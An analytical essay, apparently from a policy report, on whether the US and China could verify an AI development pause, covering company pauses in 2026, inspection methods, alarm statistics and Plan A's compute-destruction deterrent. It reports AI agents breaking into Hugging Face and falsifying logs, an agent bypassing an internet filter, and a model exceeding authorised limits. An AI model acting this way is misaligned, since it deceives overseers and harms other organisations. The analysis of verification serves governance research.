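Much of the suspicion in the researchers' account comes from American sources. They quote David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. They also cite OpenAI head Sam Altman, who had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and an industry analyst who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the competition or gain time for itself. Critics at home had given foreign readers a ready-made case against the proposal, but those readers could easily overlook the critics' own commercial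 or political motives.

Anthropic's wider policy gives a suspicious reader further grounds for doubt, because the company favours both a lead over China and a joint pause with it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips and so give the United States and its allies a lead, at least for a time. He wrote that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance and not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

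Part of the answer is that Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On this reasoning, a lead gives a developer time to stop and fix problems without falling behind. If the lead is too small, only an agreement that also stops the rival can provide that time. The February change is therefore consistent with the June proposal.

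Anthropic's conditions for pausing look less generous from Beijing. China could stay far behind, which would let Anthropic pause, or it could join a pause that began with the Americans ahead. Either way, the Americans would keep their lead. The withdrawn pledge also weakens any later promise. Anthropic made a public commitment and dropped it when competition made it hard to keep, and a rival would expect the same pressure to return during an agreed pause.

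On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer. The Fudan University researchers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely. The order restricted access to the models rather than their development. Chinese readers who already suspected that safety was a cover for containment could easily have taken the order as confirmation.

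### Pauses that no rival had agreed to

No governments negotiated any of the company pauses of 2026. Each company decided for itself what to stop, asked for no foreign restraint in return and could resume when it chose.

Accidents prompted most of these decisions. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July and falsified logs to hide it. OpenAI then halted some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

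| Company and month | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and the largest planned run of that kind | The large run restarted on 28 August, and the GPT-6 Astra model began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | The company released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
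| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | The halt did not cover less capable models, and OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

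OpenAI announced its September halt publicly, but the press disagreed about the reason. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an agent that bypassed an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Headlines described a pause in training, although the halt also covered testing and some uses of finished models. A foreign intelligence service that relied on these reports could have misjudged what OpenAI had stopped and why.

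Both companies gave something up by halting, but that does not show that either would keep an agreement with a rival. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company has good reason to stop, whatever it thinks of China, because it wants to repair its systems and avoid lawsuits or regulation. Better evidence would come from a company that stopped profitable and apparently safe work because a competitor had promised to do the same.

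Amodei moved towards that idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). These reciprocal commitments between rivals concerned inspection and did not require either company to stop anything.

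ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, which had asked for coordinated pacing. Nobody had yet agreed on a pace, though critics could still see the release as hypocrisy.

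The American government did not adopt the idea. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. A few days later Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. A Chinese analyst judging whether Washington would honour a pause would have to weigh the views of a president with two years left in office against those of politicians who might replace him.

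### What officials say and what they believe

Almost everything in this record is a public statement. In Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", and he then told NBC that he and Xi were very concerned about it. He may believe both, or he may have been speaking to investors in one case and to worried voters in the other. His words alone are not enough to tell which.

Conduct is sometimes better evidence than official statements. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the US defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign competitors. Yet the NSA reportedly went on using Anthropic's Mythos model, evidently because it found the model too useful to give up. Chinese analysts who took the designation at face value would have underestimated how much of Anthropic's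 technology the American government was keeping.

Some Chinese laboratory heads admit that they lack chips. The admission is more credible than a boast because it embarrasses them, but they might also be hoping for more state money or looser American controls. Remler thinks they mean it, and the large funding gap that Sheehan describes fits his view. Neither the admissions nor the funding gap shows what Chinese leaders would do with more chips.

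People who attended the Geneva talks could observe that the Chinese delegates changed the subject to export controls, but they could only infer why. Sullivan spoke after leaving office, so he had less need to defend current policy, though he still had a reputation to protect. The delegation's instructions might show whether Beijing feared a trap, doubted the danger or wanted chips, but historians waited decades for similar Cold War papers.

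## What can inspection establish about retained capabilities?

During a pause, inspectors could try to establish what a rival has, how it is using it, and what it intends to do later. They can count chips, and with the right equipment they may be able to check what the chips have computed. They cannot examine a plan that a leader has kept to himself or has not yet made.

Most technical work on inspection concerns which capabilities a side possesses and how it uses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to confirm four things: that declared computing jobs ran as their owner says, that the resulting models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden. The paper is a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and has not yet been peer reviewed.

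Baker and colleagues aim to detect only large-scale work, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. By the draft's figures, a forbidden training run would take one H100 chip about 280,000 hours, so 2,000 H100s could finish it in about six days. An inspection system could therefore meet Baker and colleagues' goal and still miss a violation of MIRI's limit.

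### What a party has

Inspectors need no new technology to count chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say inspectors with access could begin immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

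Chips that have already changed hands are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Public records are little help, though intelligence agencies presumably know more. Epoch AI's dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters by computing power in early 2025, and its coverage of Chinese companies was especially poor.

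A missing chip is also ambiguous evidence of a government's intentions. A company that bought smuggled chips would want to hide them from customs officers and American prosecutors whether or not its government planned a breakout. If inspectors later found the chips, they would know that a declaration was false, but not who had ordered the false declaration or why.

Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most because they sit in giant data centres and the rest through the chipmakers' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten. Plan A also calculates that a rival that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

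A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the scenario's team, quotes a more detailed estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and the American response are competent. The writers think there is an 80% chance that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median, which doesn't account for later detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

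These numbers are judgements, and they support very different conclusions depending on the agreement. Under MIRI's limit, the hidden stock would be a disaster, because 1.5 million H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about 11 minutes. Plan A treats the same stock as tolerable because everyone else has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario's 2029, and a project with less than 1% of the total would probably advance slowly.

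Their comparison depends on algorithmic progress. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the hidden project learned all of them, then after about four and a half years 1.5 million chips could do what 200 million could do at the start. The team proposes letting compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. They would worry much more if the deal began after AI had started to speed up AI research.

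### How the chips are used

If inspectors have counted 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre, those chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The owner can then use compute accounting, which means keeping a register of every job to show that too little chip time is left over for a violation. A forbidden run of 280,000 chip-hours would take up about 4% of the month's chip time, so a register that accurately accounted for 97% would rule out a run within that month, but not one spread over two months. To rule out a run spread over a year, the register would have to account for about 99.7% of the chip time.

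The owner could also disguise forbidden work as permitted jobs. Inspectors can check for this by re-running parts of randomly chosen jobs and comparing the results. Suppose they sample 100 jobs a month, the register lists jobs of equal size, and re-running always exposes a false entry. If the owner did the forbidden run in one month, inspectors would have a 98% chance of detecting it that month. If the owner spread the run over a year, they would have only a 27% chance each month. Their overall chance would reach 98% by the end of the year, but the model would be finished by then.

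To re-run a job, inspectors need the owner's code and data, which the owner will not want to hand over. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this:

1. Hardware in the data centre turns each piece of data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and gives the code to the inspectors. They cannot work backwards from the code to the data.
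2. Later, the inspectors choose which pieces they want to check, and the owner sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. The neutral centre calculates the code again. If it matches, the owner has not altered the data.
4. The centre runs the agreed tests on the data and releases only the results.

The hardware in the first step could be the AI chip itself. Some chips already have security features that let them produce a signed statement of what they ran, which is called attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such features could report how much compute a job used, which data and training techniques went into it, and how a model was deployed. But a rival has to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the full structure of a leading-edge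 chip without destroying it, so neither American nor Chinese inspectors could be certain what a chip designed by the other country does.

Separate devices avoid some of this problem because both sides can build them together from simpler parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record a code for all the data that passed, and an auditor could later demand to see the original data. This is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work over those cables. A violator could still train a forbidden model and leave it inside the cluster for later use, so inspectors would also need some way to check what the chips are doing.

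Power meters can help show whether a site did more computing than it declared, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify the type of work from power use alone if a state was trying to mislead them.

These methods are little help in finding copies of model weights that a party made before the devices arrived. Plan A's auditors also still have to judge from the content of AI research whether the research serves safety or capabilities.

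### What people can reveal

Inspectors can learn what engineers are working on through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of both is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a secret project, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Harack and colleagues would use information from staff alongside technical checks and would not make an agreement depend on that information alone.

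A secret project may be harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 18% if 10 people know and 64% if 50 do. But their decisions may not be independent. If the staff all fear the same police or believe in the same cause, adding more of them may hardly raise the chance of a report. The Soviet germ weapons programme involved dozens of institutes, yet no senior scientist defected until 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed.

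National intelligence services can look for secret sites without the rival's permission. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could provide reliable, continuing access to the details of all of a rival's computing, but they think it limits how far a state can get away with false declarations. Baker and colleagues add that third parties find intelligence evidence harder to verify. If a government cannot name its source, even an excellent one, other members of the agreement have to take its word.

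People and stolen documents are also the only sources of direct evidence about intentions. An engineer may know that managers have told her team to stay ready for a restart in June. She probably won't know whether the head of state has approved a breakout, and he may not have decided yet. Even a truthful interview would not resolve Copeland's worry about what later leaders may want.

### How mature the methods are

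The technical reports agree that access can replace some technology. Their assessments, together with what each method can show, come to roughly this:

| Method | What a party has | How it uses it | What it intends | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and sales records | Good for declared chips | Little | Almost nothing | Usable now, with access |
| Data-centre registers and re-running | Little | Good if both sides trust the re-running | Little | Needs a jointly trusted data centre |
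| Attestation by the chips | Identity and possibly location | Potentially the most detailed | Almost nothing | Some features exist, but their security against a state is unproven |
| Network taps and power meters | Little | Can expose work that does not match the register | Almost nothing | Early devices, with the analysis unfinished |
| Resident inspectors and interviews | Staff and equipment they can see | Good inside places they can enter | What staff know of plans | Usable now, with access |
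| Whistleblowers and national intelligence | Sometimes hidden sites | Sometimes secret projects | Sometimes real plans | In use now, with unknown coverage |

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. Devices separate from the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. They were least hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expected verification to improve only from very limited to limited over the same five years, so these methods would largely not cover deployed military systems during a pause.

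Other estimates are roughly similar. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. But they warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states can get around both chip-based and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

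Work on real hardware has since begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, an engineering firm, is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to test a system that re-runs computations. The startup Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers with verification mechanisms, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them. Lucid's project is the more useful test because that team controls the test plan and publishes its negative findings too. Both projects are far smaller than the sites an agreement would have to cover. Amodo also has a commercial interest in the field, and its account gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

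### Three inspections or seven?

Better instruments would not remove the tradeoff between detecting cheating and disclosing secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff makes arms control rare, because the access that reassures a state may also show it a rival's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reassures one side without exposing the other too much. The tradeoff is worst when states cannot learn enough from outside and must inspect sites where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

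Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about the security risks of inspection to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what passes between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. A rival would want this information to estimate breakout time during a pause, but it would be equally useful for planning an attack.

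Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, illustrates the political side with the dispute over inspections that kept the 1963 treaty from banning underground nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. In Daley's account, each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical calculation.

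Science could not settle how many visits to allow each year, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each visit had a 10% chance of exposing a secret testing programme and a 5% chance of giving away a military secret. Three visits a year would have a 27% chance of exposing the programme and a 14% chance of giving away a secret. Seven visits would raise those chances to 52% and 30%. A government could not decide from these figures alone whether the better chance of detection was worth the greater risk of losing a secret.

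Suppose better analysis doubles what inspectors learn from each visit, about violations and secrets alike. Three visits would then expose a secret programme 49% of the time and give away a secret 27% of the time, both almost as often as seven visits did before. The Americans could have accepted the Soviet offer of three visits, but the Soviets would have had nearly as much reason to refuse three as they had to refuse seven.

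Daley's main argument about AI is that software that can spot a forbidden run in a mass of records can also use them to work out how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when it combines the records with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from data its rival has stored. It will therefore restrict what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the other side more afraid of spying.

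Daley proposes filterability, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. In the example above, a filter that doubled detection without raising the risk to secrets would make three visits nearly as effective at detection as seven, while the risk from those three visits stayed at 14%. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose has the same purpose. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that a whole inspection system could do this against a hostile state.

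His feedback loop is also a conjecture, because nobody has measured whether better analysis helps detection more than it helps spying, and the balance may differ between methods. A signed statement that chips are switched off reveals much less than a log of everything they ran. A party that wants to show it is keeping chips only as insurance could therefore store them unused, and inspectors would learn little that an attacker could exploit beyond the chips' number and location.

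### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, think governments need not wait for better devices. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through the data centres, question employees and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI agents would help them search the files. Choussat and Khoja point out that AI companies already record most of this information for their own purposes.

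Resident inspectors would fill some of the gaps that machine records leave. They could ask why a team started an experiment and compare the answer with the team's messages from the week before. They could also enforce narrower rules than a cap on training size, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised. A declared laboratory would find it very hard to hide a large forbidden training run from inspectors with this access.

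Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that inspections would enable espionage by arguing that laboratories have little left to protect. Researchers change employers, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide channels, while spies can bribe staff or break into networks. If a foreign government can already steal most of a laboratory's methods, admitting its inspectors adds less risk than it seems.

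The answer is partly convincing for commercial secrets, although a rival would learn less by stealing methods piecemeal, at some risk of arrest, than by reading everything legally. Inspectors would also bring the best methods home, where a hidden project could use them, a problem that a commenter raised when discussing Plan A with the AI Futures Project. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking to prevent hidden projects and say that an audit of the main suppliers would give a confident count. But Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips has a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which suggests that the count would be least reliable in the country the Americans most want to inspect.

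Choussat and Khoja's answer doesn't address the danger of attack that Coe and Vaynman describe. Choussat and Khoja themselves say that if a country refused or withdrew access, a rival could slow that country's AI development with export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of suppliers. Inspectors who had spent a year among the machines and logs would know where such an attack would do the most harm. A Chinese official could conclude from the same article that admitting inspectors would make China easier to sabotage if the agreement failed. Iran has given a similar reason for keeping inspectors out.

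Military work would add to the resistance to inspection. Inspectors who read a company's messages would learn what it does for its country's armed forces and intelligence agencies. The government would therefore probably want to exempt some rooms, staff or files, and forbidden work could continue under any of these exemptions. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment so that later inspections reveal less. That would help with new buildings, but it wouldn't separate staff who do both kinds of work, such as the engineers Anthropic reportedly sent to the NSA, who also work on the company's models.

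Choussat and Khoja cite as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors could confirm a number without reading a base's correspondence, whereas whole-lab inspection works because it exposes nearly everything. It could probably verify a pause at commercial laboratories now if both governments accepted that exposure. They might accept it after a serious accident, at least for long enough to build something less intrusive, which is how Choussat and Khoja expect it to be used. The objection that inspectors could spy is much stronger for sites that also serve armies and intelligence agencies.

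### When the alarm is wrong

Even good inspectors will sometimes accuse a party that is complying. Suppose they review a country's records over 100 periods, and the country breaks the rules in 10 of them. If the inspectors detect 80% of violations, they will catch eight and miss two. If they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the 90 compliant periods, they will raise nine false alarms. Fewer than half of their 17 alarms will be right, even though the review seems fairly accurate.

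The alarms are even less reliable when a country mostly complies. With only one violation in 100 periods, the same review would produce about 10 false alarms and have an 80% chance of catching the violation, so about one alarm in 13 would be right.

A second check changes the result, but the parties have to decide how to combine the two checks. In the table, the second check is assumed to have the same error rates as the first and to make its errors independently.

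| When the inspectors raise an alarm | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |
| Only if both checks agree | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 88% |
| If either check finds something | 9.6 | 0.4 | 17.1 | 36% |

Requiring both checks to raise an alarm before acting removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses more violations. A government that fears one decisive breakout would prefer to act on an alarm from either check, while one that fears the collapse of a sound agreement would want alarms from both. The two governments could use identical instruments and still disagree about when to act, much as Washington and Moscow disagreed about the number of visits.

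It is hard to make two checks independent. Suppose half of the nine false alarms came from a faulty chip inventory that both checks used. The second check would repeat all of those errors, leaving about five false alarms instead of one, and only 56% of the confirmed alarms would be right. A power meter and an interview are more likely to fail for different reasons than two analyses of the same inventory. The many American reports on Iraq's weapons also shared sources, so they added less evidence than the same number of independent reports would have.

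Many findings would remain ambiguous. If inspectors apply the second check only after an alarm, it will confirm about seven of the 17 alarms and fail to confirm about 10. One or two of those 10 would still be real violations, so the chance of a violation after an unconfirmed alarm is 16%, up from 10% before any check. That risk does not justify ending a pause, but it is too high to ignore.

The parties need to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because they will trust each other least just after one. In Daley's design, a jointly run secretariat compares records with chip inventories and asks for limited access to a site when they don't match. The parties define a significant breach and its consequences beforehand. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility that automated systems would handle routine checks and pass the rare ambiguous result to people. Each step also needs a deadline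 that fits within the time available to respond. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

Such a procedure can produce new evidence before anyone enters the building. Suppose that after an unconfirmed alarm, compliant countries admit inspectors 95% of the time and violators 40% of the time. A refusal would raise the estimated chance of a violation from 16% to 70%, while consent would lower it to 8%. But if compliant countries refused half the time because they feared spying, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 19%. Inspectors would then learn almost nothing unless the country let them in.

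## Which commitments make retained capabilities less threatening?

Parties to a pause can also make commitments about the capabilities they keep. A commitment may reduce what a party could do with its chips and models, or it may reveal something about what the party wants, but few commitments do both well.

### Destroying and sealing

A state that destroys chips lengthens its breakout time and, provided it has no others hidden, sends a costly signal. Sealing chips in a guarded store is cheaper and easier to reverse. The owner can break the seals at any time, so its breakout time hardly changes, but it can no longer start a breakout in secret.

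That warning can give a government enough time to respond. The government in the earlier example needed five months to notice a six-month breakout and three more to respond, so it finished two months too late. If the rival's chips were in a store with cameras and the government learned of a broken seal within a day, it would finish responding almost three months before the breakout was complete. The inspected IRA arms dumps worked in much the same way, since the guns still fired but nobody could remove them unnoticed.

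| Commitment | What the owner could still do | What a rival learns about its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy chips | Break out with hidden or newly made chips | A good deal, if hidden stocks are unlikely |
| Seal chips under cameras | Break out openly after breaking the seals | A little, since the owner gives up income and secrecy but keeps the option |
| Delete model weights | Run any copy it has secretly kept | Almost nothing |
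| Seal one copy of the weights and delete the rest | Run the sealed copy openly, or a hidden one in secret | Almost nothing at first, but a hidden copy found later would look worse |

An honest state that deletes every copy of a model looks the same to an inspector as a violator that deletes all but one. A state might hide a copy because it fears having nothing to restart from if the agreement fails. Letting it keep one sealed copy under the rival's cameras gives it less need to hide another, so inspectors who found a hidden copy would have better reason to suspect a planned breakout.

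One of Plan A's writers suggests that a country could stockpile huge numbers of chips that have one model's weights built into their circuits and can run nothing else. The model would be one whose makers had given up some efficiency to make it safer. A rival would find such chips unusually easy to interpret. The chips could not train a successor, although the model they ran might still help researchers design one.

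### Limiting the growth of compute

Plan A lets compute grow while it holds back algorithmic progress. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the plan's figures to explain why this is dangerous. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

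A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. This makes the one-day figure doubtful. But even if the explosion took two months instead of two weeks, a rival would have far less time than the roughly seven months that Gan's model requires.

Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal failed, anyone racing would first have to build more data centres. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later by adding chips, whereas they would struggle to destroy data centres that their economies relied on.

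In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, calls this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers to add chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because safer methods may need ten times as much computing power.

A freeze on chip numbers removes one cause of shrinking breakout time. Accepting the freeze is also some evidence that a party doesn't plan to break out late with far more chips, since the freeze would hinder that plan. It is little evidence against a plan to break out in the first few months, because a party with that plan would have little reason to object.

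### Mongolia, Canada and the agreed reserves

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A is meant to benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. Its safeguard for chips built after the deal is mutually assured compute destruction, which gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres.

Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways to let each country put the other's chips out of use if the deal collapsed. The chips could be built to stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival government. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese forces could move into the American sites and American forces into the Chinese ones. The staff would presumably wreck the chips as they left, so neither side would capture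 them. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because a state might hack the chips to run without the messages but could not easily move a data centre.

One of the plan's writers argues that if the sites were far from the rival, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, one side would be more likely to seize and keep them, and both might decide that destroying them wasn't worth the effort. Sites on home territory would create another problem, because China, for example, would have to fire missiles at Virginia to destroy them, which could start a world war.

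After the destruction, both countries would fall back on agreed reserves, which the plan calls cold storage. These would be small enough to be less frightening and would reflect the balance of compute before the deal. Forethought gives the shares in the scenario:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserves only | 80% | 8% | 12% |

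Everyone would have much less compute, but the United States would go from having less than twice as much as China to having ten times as much. A president who wanted a larger lead would therefore have a reason to end the deal. Chinese officials would know this and might treat an American complaint about a violation as a pretext. Reserves closer to the 2040 shares would weaken the incentive to end the deal, but the United States would have to give up much of the lead it had before signing.

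If a state agrees to keep its chips where its rival could destroy them, that is some evidence of good faith, because a state planning to violate the pause would not want its chips exposed. The evidence is weaker if the state may have a secret site, or if it expects that its rival would not dare to destroy the chips.

### Would either side carry out the threat?

Davidson doubts that the ability to destroy each other's data centres would deter cheating under Plan A. Fear of retaliation prevents the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it could prevent a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own.

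Suppose China values its exposed chips at 10 and avoiding defeat in a race to superintelligence at 40. Destroying the American chips makes sense only if China thinks the violation has more than a 25% chance of leading to that defeat. If China's economy later depends on AI so heavily that its exposed chips are worth 30, the threshold rises to 75%. The threat to destroy American chips therefore weakens as compute grows, which is also when a breakout would be fastest.

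Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive so that no government threatens it over a lesser dispute, such as one about tariffs. He expects governments to use ordinary diplomatic pressure in those cases. He accepts that a country with a plausible safety argument might build superintelligence anyway, betting that its rivals won't carry out their threat. He thinks the world would still be better off than in today's race, because several years of slower, more open research would have come first.

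The rival might have to destroy much more than the data centres. Forethought points out that a violator with its chip factories and robots intact could soon rebuild, so the rival would have to destroy those too, which by then would mean most of the physical economy. Even a few days' hesitation might give the violator time to copy its weights to a safe place, disable the locks on its chips and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests that countries keep their armed forces away from their own data centres.

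He also raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would trigger an attack, and the arrangement would contradict the Shenzhen understanding on human control.

### Exposed compute as a target

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable may produce instability. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike give a government time to check whether a warning is real. A government with valuable data centres exposed to attack might lose them by waiting, so it would be under pressure to strike first, seize the rival's sites or act on a false alarm.

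A critical review of the plan, which drew a reply from the AI Futures Project, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a verdict from a panel of experts who seldom agree. The reviewer also imagines China destroying everyone's compute because its economy depends less on AI than America's does, and not in response to a breakout.

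The plan's defenders reply that nobody could gain by seizing a data centre whose staff would wreck the chips. They also intend the destruction to offer a way out of a wider war, since each side could remove the threat without bombing the other's cities. These replies address theft better than they address an attack meant to weaken a rival. The incentive to strike first depends on whether the attacker could save its own chips. If both sides are sure to lose everything outside the reserves, the first to strike gains only any relative advantage the reserves provide. If one side could secretly disable the locks and defend its sites, striking first would be much more attractive. Inspectors would therefore have to check both what each side's compute was being used for and whether it remained vulnerable.

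Host countries might also refuse. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Kokotajlo, he said negotiators could choose other countries and that many would welcome the influence. Mongolia, which has no AI industry of its own, could ask for a view into the data centres or part ownership. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states.

Kokotajlo's answer explains why a government might sign, but a later government could demand more money or threaten to shut the sites. He acknowledges that the hosts would gain the power to destroy the chips. Negotiators would also have few hosts to choose from, because the scheme needs countries close to the United States or China.

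### Two estimates of failure

One of Plan A's writers has published a personal estimate of a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the other parties to the deal, or come close enough to force them to act. A colleague on the project gives a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline within ten years. Both figures are judgements, since no such deal has ever existed.

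A 50% chance of collapse over ten years equals about 7% a year if the risk is constant. That average understates the problem under Plan A, because compute would have grown so much by the ninth year that a collapse then would be far more dangerous than one in the first.

The 20% figure is surprisingly high given the team's view that a hidden project would have too few chips to advance quickly. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that radical new designs that need little compute seem rare. The figure would make more sense if hidden projects benefited greatly from published research over a decade.

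The writer considers breakdown the larger risk overall. If that is right, the reserves and the means of destroying extra chips deserve at least as much attention as the search for hidden chips.

### When should the limits end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied state could leave.

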